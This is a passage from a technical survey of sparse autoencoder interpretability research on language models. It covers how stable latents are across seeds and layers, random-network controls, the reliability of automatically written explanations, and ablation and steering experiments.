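Delisle and Tan ranked latents in this way and checked whether the top 50 recurred in an SAE trained with another seed. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other SAE. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of a random 50. Tiles made up only about 1% of the live latents in each model.

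Their solution, called the bypass, removes the PC1 part of each activation before it reaches the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i + \big(\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\big)\mathbf{v}.$$

The bypass still gives the model the PC1 signal it needs, but the SAE no longer has to represent that signal. In models whose most important latents had been unusually unstable, the bypass raised the shared portion of the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside PC1 by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by up to 4.9% in the others. Part of the gain comes from the one extra number that the bypass passes along.

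The comparison between layers comes from a separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers. It used only two seeds.

| Layer | PC1's share of variance | Top 50 shared, standard | Top 50 shared, bypass | All live latents shared, standard | All live latents shared, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.8% | 14% | 68% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| 12 | 93.0% | 8% | 92% | 63.2% | 62.4% |
| 23 | 11.1% | 96% | 92% | 64.6% | 63.7% |

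Without the bypass, the most important latents seem far less reliable in the middle layer than in the last one, but with it they are equally reliable in both. Fewer of the early layer's latents recur overall, and the bypass does not help with that. The reason is unclear, but anyone comparing early latents with middle ones can expect more of the early ones to depend on the seed. Even in the better layers, over a third of all latents have no match in the other run.

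Stability also depends on the activation function. The top 50 were unstable with TopK, BatchTopK and the version of JumpReLU that Delisle and Tan used in their main comparison. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, at least 95% of the top latents recurred in each of eight models. The L1 penalty favours one aligned latent over two tilted ones because the tilted pair needs a larger total strength. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised the shared portion of GPT-2's top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. This may be the easiest fix for someone training new SAEs, but it does not correct variance explained.

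Leaving out the first token is enough for some models. It reduced PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia-160M the share only fell from 92% to 88%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it hardly changed, because other tokens also have massive activations. Another option is to remove activations more than five times the median length. In Qwen3-8B this excluded about 0.8% of tokens and reduced PC1's share at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. However, an SAE trained without these activations may reconstruct them very badly, so a loss test should keep the model's own activations for those tokens.

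The size of the problem also depends on passage length. Delisle and Tan mostly used passages of at most 128 tokens, so first tokens were fairly common in their data. When they tested a published Pythia-160M SAE on 2,049-token passages instead of 128-token ones, PC1's share of the variance fell from 88% to 33%. The variance explained by the SAE fell from 97.6% to 88.1%, although the SAE did slightly better outside PC1. SAEs trained on long passages may therefore be less affected than these experiments suggest.

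In the vision model DINOv2, the first principal component (PC1) accounted for 96% of the variance at a middle layer. SAEs explained 98.7% of the total variance there but only 66% of the variance outside PC1. The bypass improved this by just one percentage point.

### Fixing L0, the penalty or the quality

One advantage of a fixed penalty is that an extra active latent adds the same amount to the loss at every layer, so L0 can vary with the number of features in the activations. But this works only if the activations have a common scale across layers, and a few massive activations can distort the scale of the rest. Suppose that 1% of tokens have activations 100 times as long as the others. The mean squared length is then about 101 times that of an ordinary token, so dividing by its square root shrinks ordinary activations about tenfold. By the earlier derivation, the L1 penalty on them is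 effectively ten times as strong as it would be at a layer with no massive activations.

Without normalisation, a penalty chosen for one set of activations can be badly wrong for another. To get an L0 near 64 from ReLU SAEs on middle layers, Delisle and Tan needed a penalty of 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.9 for Gemma 2 9B.

Another option is to hold reconstruction quality constant across layers, for example by finding the L0 at which each layer's SAE explains 80% of the variance outside PC1. The L0 each layer needs is then informative in itself. However, this takes several training runs per layer, and the final SAEs may differ greatly in L0, which is a serious drawback when comparing abstraction. Gao and colleagues found that as L0 increased, short token patterns explained latents less well, while single latents became better at predicting labels such as topic. A layer could therefore look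 more abstract just because its SAE had a higher L0.

Fixing L0 avoids this, so it is the best default for such a comparison, but layers may differ in how many features they have per token. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* uses 16 active latents at all ten points in the model. The SAEs explained nearly all the variance at the input and the least at layer 6, then partly recovered in later layers. Sixteen latents were probably more than enough at the input and too few at layer 6, where each latent may have had to cover several features.

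Training SAEs at two or three values of L0 per layer would show whether the comparison depends on the choice of L0. If layer 12 has more abstract latents than layer 19 at L0s of 20, 60 and 120, the result does not depend on any one setting. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs in similar L0 ranges of 10–20, 30–60 and 90–150. Two SAEs in the same range could still differ almost twofold in L0, so measured L0s are a better guide than the range labels. When L0s do not match exactly, interpolating between runs makes the comparison fairer. Gao and colleagues did this when comparing activation functions.

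### What it costs

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per activation. An SAE with 16,384 latents therefore needs

$$2 \times 2{,}304 \times 16{,}384 = 75{,}497{,}472$$

weights, or about 75 million, plus a small number of biases and thresholds. One SAE for every layer comes to 1.96 billion weights, about three quarters of the model's own 2.6 billion parameters. With standard 32-bit training, each weight takes about 16 bytes of memory for its value, its gradient and two running averages. That is 1.2 gigabytes for one SAE and 31 gigabytes for all 26.

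Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of this width on 4 billion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ for each SAE. Running the model over the same text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or $2.1 \times 10^{19}$, which is as much as training 11 or 12 SAEs. Running the model again for every SAE would therefore take far more computation than training the SAEs.

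Saving the activations avoids having to regenerate them but takes a lot of disk space. Each token needs 9,216 bytes per layer, so 4 billion tokens fill 37 terabytes for one layer and nearly a petabyte for all 26. The 300 million tokens used for the GPT-2 small SAEs would need only about 0.9 terabytes per layer, partly because that model has 768 numbers per activation. Lieberum and colleagues estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them once more. If the settings are known in advance, a single pass can feed all the SAEs directly, without storing the activations.

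Academic groups can manage smaller projects. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes training three networks at each of the 18 layers of Gemma 1 2B, on 150 million tokens. Each run took about 3 hours on four TPU chips, so running all 54 in sequence would take about a week.

SAEs at three depths are enough to test the middle-layer claim. Training with three values of L0 and two seeds at each depth gives 18 SAEs with 1.36 billion weights in total, fewer than one SAE for each of the 26 layers would have. The repeats are more useful here than extra layers, because a single run per layer cannot separate the effect of depth from the effects of sparsity and chance.

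### A checklist

| Item | Hold fixed across layers | Report for each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The same tokens, passage length and exclusions | Number of tokens used |
| Scale | The same normalisation rule | The scaling factor and PC1's share of variance |
| Massive activations | The same treatment, such as the bypass | Tokens removed, if any |
| SAE | Site, width and activation function | Dead latents, counted over the same number of tokens |
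| Sparsity | The same two or three target L0s | The measured L0 |
| Training | Number of steps, batch size and learning-rate schedule | Whether the loss had levelled off |
| Quality | The same held-out text | Variance explained, in total and outside PC1, and the rise in model loss |
| Chance | At least two seeds | The share of latents that recur, both overall and among those under study |

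## What sparse autoencoders find at each depth, and how it compares with random controls

SAEs find clearly abstract features in the middle layers of large language models. It is harder to show whether these layers hold more of them than other layers do, because some of the best-known results come from a single layer and SAEs can produce interpretable latents even from an untrained network.

### The middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

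One latent in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. They tested it on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In every example they showed, this latent had the highest average activation of any in the SAE. It also fires on images of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

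A latent for errors in code is more abstract, because the errors share no vocabulary. It fires on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero, and on invalid input to a function. It does not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it does not just detect typos.

Another latent responds to functions that add numbers. In one test, a function named "bar" called a second function. The latent fired on "bar" when the second function added its inputs but not when it multiplied them, so the token alone cannot explain the difference.

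Templeton and colleagues picked some of their examples because they were easy to interpret, and warn that these do not represent the SAE as a whole. Most of the code latents they looked at were narrower than the error latent, which was the only one they had found that covered many programming languages. Some Python latents also activated on related languages such as Java, but not on distant ones such as Haskell.

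The same layer also contains token-level latents. In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to predict how he feels. Apart from latents that fire on the start of the text, the most active one represents a need to be alone. The next two most active fire on "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and on the word "alone". Picking out striking examples can therefore make a layer look more abstract than a random sample of its latents would.

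The SAE also misses many features. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it occurred in the training data. The chance reached 50% for concepts that occurred slightly less than once per $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of live latents (about 12 million in the largest SAE).

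This threshold could affect comparisons between layers. Suppose a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens, split equally among five languages, so that each language's version occurs once in 50 million. If a middle layer represents all five versions with one feature, an SAE with 12 million live latents has a good chance of finding it. If an early layer has a separate feature for each language, the SAE will probably miss all five. The early SAE would then show too few language-specific features, which would make the early layer look more abstract than it is.

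All of these latents come from a single layer. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton used SAEs to examine the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that earlier studies of individual neurons had missed. One would expect curve detectors early in a classifier, but the study does not show how SAE features change towards the output.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compares features across depths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features active on a passage and on its translation overlapped most in the middle layers, while features near the input and output were more specific to one language. This supports the idea that middle layers hold more abstract features more directly than the Sonnet examples do. The features came from a type of transcoder, though, so ordinary residual-stream SAEs may not show the same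 pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, as an earlier section described, features shared between languages were most dominant in the early layers, perhaps because many of them respond to punctuation or digits.

### Interpretable latents from random transformers

Heap and colleagues tested whether SAE results depend on what a model has learned. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and each was trained on 100 million tokens.

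For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen latents. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether the latent fired on those tokens. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random correct marking above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table summarises the results.

| Model | What is random | Explanation score | Token distribution entropy |
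|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | High | Rises with depth |
| Re-randomised | All the weights, or all except the embedding and output weights | Similar to trained, especially in larger models | Low, with no similar rise |
| Untrained | The weights from before training | Similar to trained, especially in larger models | Low, with no similar rise |
| Control | A new embedding every time a token occurs | Near chance | High at every layer |

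The re-randomised weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In the smallest models, explanation scores differed somewhat between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear separation in a one-layer model. By 6.9 billion parameters, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped.

An SAE can find a latent that fires only on the word "papers" even in a random network, because the network still carries each token's identity from layer to layer. Such a latent is easy to explain, so a high explanation score is weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the model has learned.

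The argument is simple for a purely linear layer. Suppose an activation is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ contains the strengths of a few active features, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

Multiplying $\mathbf{x}$ by $W$ changes the feature directions, but the same few features are active at the same strengths. An SAE trained on $W\mathbf{x}$ may therefore find much the same features as one trained on $\mathbf{x}$.

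Random nonlinear layers may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random MLP and found that SAEs could represent its outputs fairly sparsely even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. They did not determine whether structure preserved from the inputs or structure created by the layers matters more in random transformers.

Token distribution entropy did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models it increased across the layers, so later latents depended less on single tokens, while the latents of random models stayed closely tied to single tokens at every layer. The rise in trained models must therefore come from learning, not just from stacking more layers.

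Heap and colleagues describe a continuing increase with depth rather than a peak in the middle. Like the nonlocality measurements, their result supports the idea that middle layers are more abstract than early ones, but not that they are more abstract than late ones.

A latent can also have high entropy because it has no clear meaning. One latent at layer 12 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on parts of "in JDK6", on unprintable characters and on pieces of a file path. Its machine-written explanation was a long list of punctuation and grammatical elements.

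In the random models, latents with higher entropy generally had worse explanation scores. The trained model showed the same broad trend, but some of its latents had both high entropy and a high score, meaning that they fired on many different tokens for a reason the explanation captured. Heap and colleagues did not report how many of these latents each layer had. Counting them by layer and subtracting the count found in a random copy of the model would test the middle-layer claim more directly than average entropy or the average explanation score.

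The wording of an explanation is also an unreliable measure of how abstract a latent is. At layer 20 of a random model, one latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The machine-written explanation described nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. A second model rating abstraction from that description alone would probably give the latent a high score, even though it detects the string "Stark".

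Explanation scores can also change with depth for reasons unrelated to abstraction. In the Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the scores tended to fall in later layers in both trained and random networks. In the model with 1 billion parameters, they did not fall overall. But when Heap and colleagues trained its SAEs on only 1 million tokens, the scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and fell sharply with depth. Researchers who train their SAEs too briefly could easily mistake this fall for a sign that deeper features are more abstract and therefore harder to explain.

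The main results held when Heap and colleagues changed the width and sparsity of the SAEs for two models, repeated the experiment on the smallest model with five seeds, and retrained some SAEs on 1 billion tokens. However, all of the models were from the Pythia family. They also cite an earlier study of chess models, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language differs because its concepts are already sparse in the input.

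### Random parts in the autoencoder

A second kind of control keeps the trained model and makes part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** Each latent reads a fixed random direction, and only its threshold and the decoder can change.
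- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Each latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, near the middle of its 26 layers. In the paper's headline comparison, the baselines scored close to the trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting concepts from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact about an entity without changing others. The 0.73 must come from the soft-frozen version, because the frozen decoder scored only 0.57–0.62 on that test and the frozen encoder about 0.63.

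The constraint on the soft-frozen SAEs is looser than it sounds. Suppose $\mathbf{r}$ is a latent's random starting direction and $\mathbf{f}$ is a real feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction

$$0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{f}$$

also has length 1. It has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $\mathbf{r}$, so it satisfies the constraint, and 0.6 with the feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in size. The latent can therefore learn a good deal about the feature without breaking the constraint, and its encoder is free to learn when to fire.

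The stricter controls did worse on several tests. JumpReLU SAEs explained 85% of the variance when fully trained, 79% with a soft-frozen decoder, 60% with a frozen encoder and 58% with a frozen decoder. With frozen encoders, only about 30% of latents had an explanation accuracy above 0.7. The evidence that SAEs learn almost nothing is therefore weaker than the headline comparison suggests. But on the single-latent concept test, a frozen decoder matched full training at one sparsity level (both scored 0.70), so that test cannot show that the learned directions are correct.

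Some of the restricted SAEs' latents also looked abstract, including one for words that express kindness and other positive traits. Such a latent could arise even if the SAE had not found one of the model's own features. If activations for related texts are close together, a random direction can sometimes separate them from other texts. Among more than 73,000 latents, some will match a recognisable concept by chance.

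For this reason, abstract latents in a middle-layer SAE are better evidence about the information in that layer than about the individual directions the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues also tested layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, but no early layer. A useful experiment would be to train a frozen-encoder SAE at every depth and see what its latents respond to. If they responded mostly to words in early layers and mostly to concepts in later ones, the change would have to come from the model's activations, because the encoder's directions are random rather than learned.

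Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with known features, so they could count how many an SAE finds. The data had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, each of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

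Real SAEs may also favour common features, as the results for Claude 3 Sonnet suggest. If so, comparisons between layers partly reflect which features are common at each depth. If a middle layer has many rare abstract features and a few common ones, its SAE may find mainly the common ones. A fair comparison should match latents from different layers by how often they fire, for example by comparing a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 only with others that fire about as often.

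### Concepts from shallow layers in ScopeSAE

Some results seem to reverse the expected order. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations from several layers of Llama 3.2 1B. For each token, they chose the layer to which the model's next-token prediction was most sensitive. GPT-4o then sorted 100 of the SAE's latents into four types based on the texts that activated them most strongly.

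The table shows which layers the activations came from. The last row adds up the paper's selection rates for individual layers and covers all tokens.

| Type of latent | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word or word family | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| One concept in different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
| Context or relation between ideas | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Punctuation, syntax or noise | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
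| All tokens | 36.6% | 26.1% | 37.3% |

For punctuation and syntax latents, 40.1% of activations came from the deepest group of layers and 25.5% from the shallowest. The deepest group's share was only slightly above the 37.3% it supplied across all latents. Concept latents differed more from the overall pattern, with three quarters of their activations coming from layers 3–5, twice the overall rate.

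This still does not show that concepts are most abstract in early layers. The selection method measures how much a small change to a layer's activation would affect the next-token prediction, and an early activation can have a large effect because many later layers build on it. Zeng and colleagues make a similar distinction and do not treat their results as evidence against the usual account of what different layers represent.

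The "shallow" and "deep" groups also span a narrower range of depths than those labels suggest. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, and the SAE could select only from layers 3 to 11, or relative depths of about 0.25 to 0.75. The deepest group therefore lies around the boundary between the middle and late thirds of the model. Because the last quarter is missing, the comparison cannot show whether token-level features become more common again near the output.

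The sample is small too. Most latents took all their activations from one layer, so the percentages depend on a limited number of latents rather than on thousands of independent tokens. In a check on 100 latents, GPT-4o put 23 in the punctuation and syntax group. With 23 latents, the difference between 40.1% and 25.5% would be only about three latents. The check put six in the context group, so the 75.7% in that row may depend on four or five.

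Some of the "concept" latents are also close to single words. One, chosen entirely from layers 3 and 4, responds to "impose", "imposed", "imposition" and "enforce". Another, from layer 3, responds to words used in comparisons, such as "than", "above" and "compared". A model could learn similar embeddings for the words in each group, so a latent might respond to all of them using little or no context. A concept latent from layer 11 responds to "positive", "negative", "favorable" and "adverse", and is not obviously more or less abstract than the other two.

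These results are a good reason not to assume that every concept latent belongs in a deep layer. One could test where the concepts are represented by training separate SAEs on layers 3, 7 and 11 and checking whether their latents respond to paraphrases that avoid the usual words.

### Early features that fade and return

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained SAEs at a few of Pythia-12B's 36 layers and applied each one to activations from all the other layers to see where its latents were active. Latents from SAEs trained at layers 0 and 2 were very active in the early layers, much less active in the middle and partly active again near the output. Latents from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near those layers.

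If the early latents detect tokens, that roughly fits what the three-zone account predicts. Sawmya and colleagues also suggest that the early and late layers may both contain token-specific details.

Their analysis of school and university subjects is harder to reconcile with that account. For most subjects, the matched latents were active in the first three layers, almost inactive through the middle layers and active again at the end. The timing varied. For example, history and business latents became inactive after layer 3, while a few philosophy latents stayed active until about layer 11. Taken literally, this would mean that the middle layers had lost information about a question's subject.

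A simpler explanation is that each SAE activated exactly one of its 512 latents on each question. A low overall percentage therefore means that nearly every question activated one of the same few latents. This can happen even if the activations differ by subject.

Suppose the activation for a question is $\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{m}$ is the same for all questions at that layer and $\mathbf{d}$ depends on the question. If latent $i$ has encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$, its score is

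$$\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}.$$

If the shared part gives one latent a score of 10 and every other latent at most 4, and the question changes any score by at most 2, the first latent always scores highest. The other 511 appear inactive, although $\mathbf{d}$ still contains the subject. The encoder that Sawmya and colleagues describe does not subtract a mean, so a change in $\mathbf{m}$ between layers could have this effect.

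Another of their results suggests that the measure is sensitive to such changes. They rotated the activations of smaller Pythia models to match those of Pythia-12B as closely as possible, then applied the same SAE. Fewer than 5% of the SAE's latents were active for the 160-million-parameter model, compared with about 95% for the 410-million-parameter model. The match between the models' local geometry also improved sharply at that size. Better alignment could explain much of the jump in active latents, even if the smaller models also represented the subjects.

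The activations came only from the last token of each exam question, which comes after all the possible answers. At layer 0, that token's activation can carry little or no information from the rest of the question, so an early latent labelled with a subject may respond mostly to how the last answer ends. Each label was also tested on only ten questions, and one latent on the chemistry list was labelled "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis".

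Subtracting each layer's average activation before applying the SAE would easily test the simpler explanation. If the subject latents then became active throughout the middle layers, their apparent disappearance would be an artefact. If they stayed inactive, a linear probe trained on the same activations could show whether the subject was still readable in another direction.

### Explanations that fail at half depth

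He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a language model to explain latents from their decoder directions. This explainer proposed several explanations for each latent, another model wrote texts to match them, and the researchers measured how strongly the texts activated the latent. They then trained the explainer to prefer the explanations whose texts produced stronger activations.

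The method was tested at five relative depths of Gemma 2 9B (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). The input score measured whether an explanation identified the inputs that activate the latent, and the output score measured whether it described the latent's effect on the model's output. A third score measured whether texts written from the explanation activated the latent. All three were highest at 0.3 and dipped at 0.5. In the later layers, the input score recovered to above 80%, while the output score fell to its lowest value at 0.9.

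The dip is consistent with the middle layer having more complicated features that are harder to put into words. But the random-transformer experiments show that explanation scores can change with depth even when the network has learned nothing. He et al. did not include a random model, and five depths in one model are too few to tell whether the dip is general or comes from one unusual SAE.

The SAE at the middle layer may have been worse. Delisle and Tan compared three wider Gemma Scope SAEs for the same model and found that the one at layer 21 explained the least variance once they excluded the largest direction. He et al. used an SAE at almost the same depth, layer 20, but it was narrower, so the two results are not directly comparable. Matching the SAEs on reconstruction outside that direction would show whether the explanations still got worse.

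The study also gives examples of how a false explanation can make a latent look abstract. GPT-5 described one latent at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, close to the model's midpoint, as representing third-person verbs ending in "-s", but sample text written from that description did not activate it at all. The trained explainer described it as representing film titles containing the word "Hates", and text written from this description activated it strongly. Anyone who classified the latent from GPT-5's description would have mistaken a very specific pattern for a broad grammatical feature.

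Such errors may be common. For two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the researchers tested the default explanations on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with descriptions. Texts written from these explanations activated the right latent only 21% of the time at one layer and 28% at the other. The trained explainer raised these figures to 46% and 55%, but many of its explanations still did not reliably describe what activates a latent. Studies that use machine-written descriptions to compare abstraction between layers should test the descriptions this way first.

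### Depth or averaging over text

Some of the abstraction that seems to come from depth might instead come from attention mixing more of the text into each position. To investigate this, one could average the activations over a chunk of text or a whole conversation turn and train an SAE on the averages.

Averaging over tokens favours broad topics even if the network doesn't change. Suppose a chunk has 50 tokens, and a feature for one word appears once, at strength 5. Its average strength is $5/50 = 0.1$. A feature for the chunk's topic appears on 30 of the tokens at strength 0.5, so its average is $30 \times 0.5/50 = 0.3$. The word feature is ten times stronger at the token where both are active, but the topic feature is three times stronger in the average. An SAE with few active latents would therefore tend to keep the word feature when given that token and the topic feature when given the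 average.

This could happen at the embedding layer too. The embeddings of words such as "goal", "striker" and "penalty" may share a direction for football, so their average would contain a strong football feature even before the network had processed the text. Abstract latents in an averaged middle layer are therefore weak evidence that depth makes features more abstract, unless an averaged embedding layer lacks them.

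Sentences that differ only in word order can help separate the effects. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same average embedding if the embeddings contain no information about position, so an averaged SAE at that layer cannot distinguish them. If a later SAE has a latent for who did the biting, the network must have used word order. A latent for animals would not require word order, even though many people would call it more abstract.

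The random transformers give some evidence that mixing tokens is not enough by itself to produce concept latents. Their attention blocks also combine information from different positions, yet their latents still depended on one or a few tokens. However, random attention may mix information too weakly or too evenly to hide a token's identity. A stronger control would average activations over the same chunks in trained and random models, train matched SAEs at several layers, and score their latents with the surface-rule test from *Beyond Token Scale*. Averaging would affect both models equally, so if the trained model's middle layers had a larger share of concept latents, the difference would have to come from what the model had learned.

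## Testing what features at each depth do to the output

A latent's top examples show when it fires, but not how it affects the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that fires on the word "primary". Greatly strengthening it made the model repeat the word "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Strengthening a latent at layer 22 instead produced a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, even though "hair" was not among the words that activated that latent most strongly.

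Choosing latents by how closely they track a behaviour has the same weakness. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that a latent with a stronger statistical link to a behaviour does not necessarily have a larger effect when edited. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that the effect can also differ between passages that activate the same latent. To find out what a latent does, researchers therefore need to edit it in many passages and record how the output changes.

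### Removing or strengthening one latent

Ablation removes a latent's contribution while the model is running. If latent $i$ has strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$, the edited activation is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i.$$

The later layers run on $\mathbf{x}'$, and the researcher compares the output with that of a normal run. Removing random latents that fire about as strongly as those being tested is a good control, because removing anything of that size may degrade the output.

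This formula leaves in place whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Some researchers instead set the latent to zero, decode, and give the model the result. That also removes the reconstruction error, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that the measured effect then combines both changes. In the two-number example from the introduction to SAEs, the activation was $(1.4, -0.8)$ and the reconstruction was $(1.4, 0)$, because the SAE had missed a feature. Subtracting latent 1 gives $(0, -0.8)$. Decoding without latent 1 gives $(0, 0)$, which deletes the missed feature too. Reconstruction error varies with depth, so this mistake could easily create a false difference between layers. One remedy is to compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one, as *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does.

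Steering adds a latent's direction, including on text where the latent would not normally fire:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \eta\,\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i,$$

where the decoder direction has length 1 and $\eta$ sets the strength. Because activations grow with depth, scaling by $\|\mathbf{x}\|$ makes the push comparable across layers. The model then writes some text, and a person or another model scores how well the text expresses the concept and whether it is still fluent. It is worth trying several strengths, since a weak push may do nothing and a strong one often produces endless repetition.

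If two latents carry the same information, ablating only one may change the output little, even though steering with it works well.

### Single-token latents at every layer

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues analysed 3.9 million latents from six models. They used SAEs from three families: Gemma Scope (which they group with the open GPT-2 small collection), Llama Scope, and BatchTopK SAEs trained by independent researchers. They studied latents that fire on one word and its variants, because it is clear which output token each should affect.

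GPT-2 small had 364 of these single-token latents, and 331 of them (91%) were in layer 0. The 1.48% quoted earlier is all 364 divided by the number of latents in one layer. They make up only about 0.12% of the latents across all 12 layers. In Gemma 2 2B, layer 0 had only 3% of the single-token latents, but the two figures are hard to compare because the researchers used different methods. For GPT-2, they looked at which words activated each latent. For Gemma, they looked for decoder directions unusually close to one token's embedding and accepted at most about 1% of each layer's latents, which forces a fairly even spread across layers.

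Layers whose counts fall well below the limit are more informative. In Gemma 2 9B, the number of latents that resemble single tokens fell from 157 at layer 4 to a low of 42 at layers 25 and 26, about 60% of the way through the model, then rose to 141 at the last layer. This fits the idea that a model's representations move away from tokens and later return to them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number fell from 328 at layer 1 to one at the last layer, with no recovery. The models probably differ because Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B uses separate ones, so this detector would miss many of Llama's output latents.

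For the ablation test, Cho and colleagues ran 4,096 passages of 128 tokens through each model. They removed each single-token latent wherever it fired and measured the change in its token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE family, the score fell significantly more than it did for control latents. The table gives the results, with average drops for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B calculated as simple averages of the paper's figures for individual layers.

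| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Average drop, first quarter of layers | Average drop, last quarter | Tokens that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 0.020 | 0.262 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 0.006 | 0.182 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 0.058 | 0.348 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 91% |
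| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 0.070 | 0.229 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | Not given | Not given | 96% |

Many of the significant effects are tiny. The median drop in Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope was 0.0024, which lowers the token's odds against an unaffected token by about 0.2%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median was 0.37, which lowers the odds by 31%. The test also measures an odd prediction. A latent for "Parks" fires at the word "Parks", where the model is already predicting the next word, so a lower score mostly means the model is less likely to write "Parks" twice in a row. It doesn't mean the model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

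In the Gemma models, the direct damage grew with depth, while deleting early latents disrupted later layers more. For Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, the paper's measure of total disruption was about 29,000 in the first quarter of the layers and 4,000 in the last. But early layers also have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, the first six layers have about 22 later layers on average, and the last six have two or three. This total would be about nine times as large for the early layers even if each later layer were disrupted equally.

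Direct damage may also grow with depth because later latents are closer to the output. A late latent's contribution reaches the output almost immediately, whereas many layers can replace or cancel an early latent's contribution. Both trends could appear even if latents at every depth represented the same kinds of things.

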